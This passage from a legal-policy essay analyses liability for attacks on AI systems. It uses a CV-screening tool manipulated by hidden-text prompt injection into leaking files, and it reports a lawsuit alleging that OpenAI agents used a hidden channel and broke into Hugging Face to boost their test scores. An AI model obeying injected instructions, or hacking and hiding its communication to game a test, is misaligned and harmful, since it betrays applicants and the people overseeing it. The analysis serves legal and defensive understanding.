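Suppose the company could stop the tool from adding any CV with hidden text to the interview list until a recruiter had read the CV. This limit would cost €8,000 a month, including the delay to honest applicants, and would cut successful attacks from 14 to 4 a month. If each successful attack does €2,000 of harm, the limit would prevent €20,000 of harm a month, so the company would be careless not to adopt it. That conclusion would change only if the harm per successful attack fell below €800.

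The test doesn't require the company to stop every attack. If a further limit cost €6,000 a month but prevented only €4,000 of harm by stopping two of the remaining four attacks, the company could reasonably do without it.

However, the €2,000 average is too low for thefts of files. At €100 per applicant, one leak does €1 million of harm, so even the earlier estimate of 0.04 leaks a month means €40,000 of expected harm a month. The company would struggle to show that letting the tool email outsiders was worth that much.

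Negligence law is a flawed way to get the company to adopt the first limit, because most of the €20,000 is the pure economic loss of applicants who missed an interview, which courts rarely compensate. The company could be plainly careless and still pay no compensation, so it would save €8,000 a month by not adopting the limit. For this kind of harm, regulators or customers have to put pressure on the company.

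### When a court blames the attacker

In US law, whether a careless party is liable for harm caused by a criminal often depends on whether that party could have foreseen the crime. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord liable after an intruder attacked a tenant in a hallway. The landlord had known about earlier crimes in the building and had let security there decline.

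Choi notes that courts have sometimes treated hijackers as a foreseeable threat. Hidden text in CVs is at least as foreseeable, since applicants already use it. A developer would have a much better excuse if no researcher had described the attack.

The question is harder when the attacker uses the AI system to harm somebody else. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company that releases a model without effective safeguards, which a criminal then uses to write a destructive computer worm. Developers' public warnings about such misuse would help victims show that it was foreseeable. But courts have protected some gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable crimes, partly because they thought allowing such claims would be bad for society. States may reach different conclusions about AI.

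A victim may also never find out that an AI system was involved. If a criminal uses a jailbroken model to steal someone's bank password, the victim will probably see only an empty account. Even a victim who wins may not recover everything. In some states, a jury can assign part of the blame to the criminal and reduce the developer's share. If the criminal is 60% to blame for €50,000 of harm and has disappeared, the victim may receive only €20,000. Under the EU directive, the victim would receive the full amount.

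### Is a chatbot a product?

American claimants can also argue that a system's design is defective. In many states, they must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. For the screening tool, they could point to a version that removes hidden text before scoring. This test resembles the one for negligence, but it applies to the tool's design instead of the company's conduct. The law firm Foley considers it unclear whether a failure to test against prompt injection would fall under negligence, product liability or some future law.

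The argument works only if the court accepts that software is a product. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on this, and the most common answer appeared to be that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical object.

A federal court in Florida took a different view in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that its app was a service and that the chatbot's words were protected speech. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas it expressed.

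This distinction would help someone suing over an adversarial attack. Using a PDF converter that passes hidden text to a model is a design choice, and a plaintiff can challenge it without objecting to any idea. But the ruling is weak authority because it came from one trial court at an early stage of a case that didn't involve an attacker. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle.

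The disagreement continues in newer cases. In *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, Rinkerman writes that it is disputed whether product liability should apply to chatbots and whether their providers must identify users likely to misuse them. He describes Florida as especially active, but isn't sure whether it will be a leader or an outlier.

### When the AI acts on its own

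Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. If the screening tool emailed 10,000 files to a stranger, for example, the company couldn't defend itself against a Californian claim by arguing that the model had made its own decision.

The section changes less in attack cases than it may seem to, because a defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that somebody else shares the blame. The screening company would rely on these arguments, since it would blame the applicant rather than the model for the hidden instruction.

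A lawsuit over OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face may be an early test of the section. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI ran hacking tests without the classifiers meant to stop dangerous cyber activity. The complaint also alleges that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel, and that about 700 took part in the break-in to get data that would raise their test scores. The agents allegedly stole credentials and uploaded malicious files, according to *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (ABC News, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

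LASST wants a court order that would stop OpenAI from accessing computers without permission, including through its agents. It isn't asking for damages. It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and the state's anti-hacking statute. Hugging Face isn't a party, so LASST has to show that it was itself harmed, and it argues that the incident forced it to divert staff and money. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

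Knowledge may be harder to prove. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that the complaint accuses the agents of "knowingly" accessing Hugging Face, and OpenAI's staff of causing this with actual knowledge or "willful blindness". Section 1714.46 stops OpenAI from blaming its agents' autonomy, but it doesn't prove what any employee knew.

No ruling in the case appears to have been reported by early December. Like the AI Office's investigation, the case concerns a developer's control of its own agents, not resistance to outside attackers. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic also regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

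### How strict liability should be

Under negligence, a careful developer doesn't pay for the attacks that still succeed. If the screening company adopts the €8,000 limit, the victims of the remaining four attacks bear €8,000 of harm a month. Under strict liability, the company would also pay for that harm, if the law recognised it. Under either rule, it would adopt the first limit and decline the second, which costs €6,000 and avoids only €4,000 of harm, so the main difference in this example is who bears the remaining loss.

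Supporters of strict liability argue that the company should bear the loss, because it profits from the tool and knows most about how to improve it. A developer that pays for every successful attack also has a reason to look for cheaper defences without waiting for a court to identify them. Choi replies that this assumes developers know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost, and that strict liability is only a penalty if they don't. He acknowledges that people who think AI isn't ready for release may want the penalty anyway. His reply is stronger for prompt injection in general than for the agency's leak, which the company could have prevented by turning off outside email.

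US courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. Van der Merwe and colleagues think releasing models capable of autonomous cyberattacks could conceivably qualify, but courts are reluctant to add new activities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated liability rules for companies with such models, according to Stanciuc. No such rule is likely to cover a screening tool.

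Choi prefers negligence because it makes courts examine what people did, such as who designed the converter, who skipped the test and who ignored the warning. But it is hard to decide what a reasonable developer would have done when experts disagree. He therefore suggests that the professional standard for doctors and lawyers may suit AI developers better. A doctor who follows an established school of practice isn't negligent, even if doctors from another school would disagree. Similarly, an AI developer wouldn't be negligent for choosing one respectable defence over another, but would be if it did something no competent developer would do.

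A whole profession may have poor habits. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios then, but Hand and his colleagues held the owners liable, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. AI security could easily have the same problem. A developer that used one of the defences Nasr and colleagues broke could have pointed out that many experts recommended it.

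A safe harbour would give developers more certainty by protecting those that follow a recognised standard. Under Ohio's safe harbour for data breaches, in place since 2018, a company that reasonably follows a listed cybersecurity framework has a defence to claims that poor security caused the breach. Unlike a vague duty of reasonable care, this gives small firms a clear target and a reason to meet it.

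But if a safe harbour's standard covers only white text and zero-size fonts, a company could fail to defend against instructions hidden in photographs and still be protected. Van der Merwe and colleagues advise legislatures to be careful about letting regulatory compliance block lawsuits, since courts can react to a new danger before a regulator updates its rules. EU product liability law is stricter. It gives manufacturers a defence if legal requirements caused the defect, but not if they followed a voluntary standard.

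A reasonable compromise would treat compliance as strong evidence of care, but allow claimants to rebut it. The screening company could rely on this evidence if it had followed a current standard and passed an outside test. An applicant could rebut it by showing that the company had known about a particular weakness and not fixed it. This would reward careful companies without excusing those that neglect security once they are certified.

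Lawsuits would not replace regulation under any of these rules. Cases can take years, most end in private settlements, and a company can't pay out more than it owns. Van der Merwe and colleagues think liability should play a role, but they would probably choose regulation if they could have only one.

### Who ends up with the loss

A manufacturer can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person under the Product Liability Directive. But businesses can largely decide among themselves who bears a loss, and the result often depends on who had the stronger negotiating position.

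Suppose the agency pays its applicants €1 million in compensation. Its contract with the screening company limits that company's liability to a year's fees (€100,000), and the screening company's contract with the AI laboratory limits the laboratory's liability to €30,000. If each firm claims as much as it can, the agency bears €900,000 of the loss, the screening company €70,000 and the laboratory €30,000. The agency bears most of the loss even though it could do the least to make the tool or the model safer.

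A better contract would set a much higher limit on compensation for data leaks. It would also specify who installs security updates, how quickly each firm must report a new attack, and who supplies evidence if someone sues. Reed Smith recommends reviewing most of these points before the new rules begin. However, a small customer may not get such terms from a large supplier. JPMorgan, for example, makes the client bear losses caused by its AI agent, according to ActuIA.

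Under the directive, a carmaker can agree in advance not to recover compensation from a small firm whose defective software it built into the car. The injured cyclist can still sue the small firm directly.

Insurance can cover part of the remaining loss, but a company with several policies may still not be covered for an attack on an AI system. A cyber policy might cover only "unauthorised access", and the insurer could argue that there was none, because the screening tool sent the email with its own permissions. A professional liability policy might cover mistakes in the company's software but exclude data leaks. A general liability policy usually covers injuries and property damage, which a leaked CV doesn't involve.

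Some insurers have also begun to exclude AI explicitly. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI. A policy with that clause would cover very little for a screening company whose only product is an AI tool.

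The company also has to give accurate information when it applies for cover. In 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a cyber policy because an electronics manufacturer had wrongly stated that it protected its systems with multi-factor authentication. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation, which left it without cover for a ransomware attack. A screening company that tells its insurer that a person reviews every outgoing email should therefore check that this is true, and that the reviewers read the emails before approving them.
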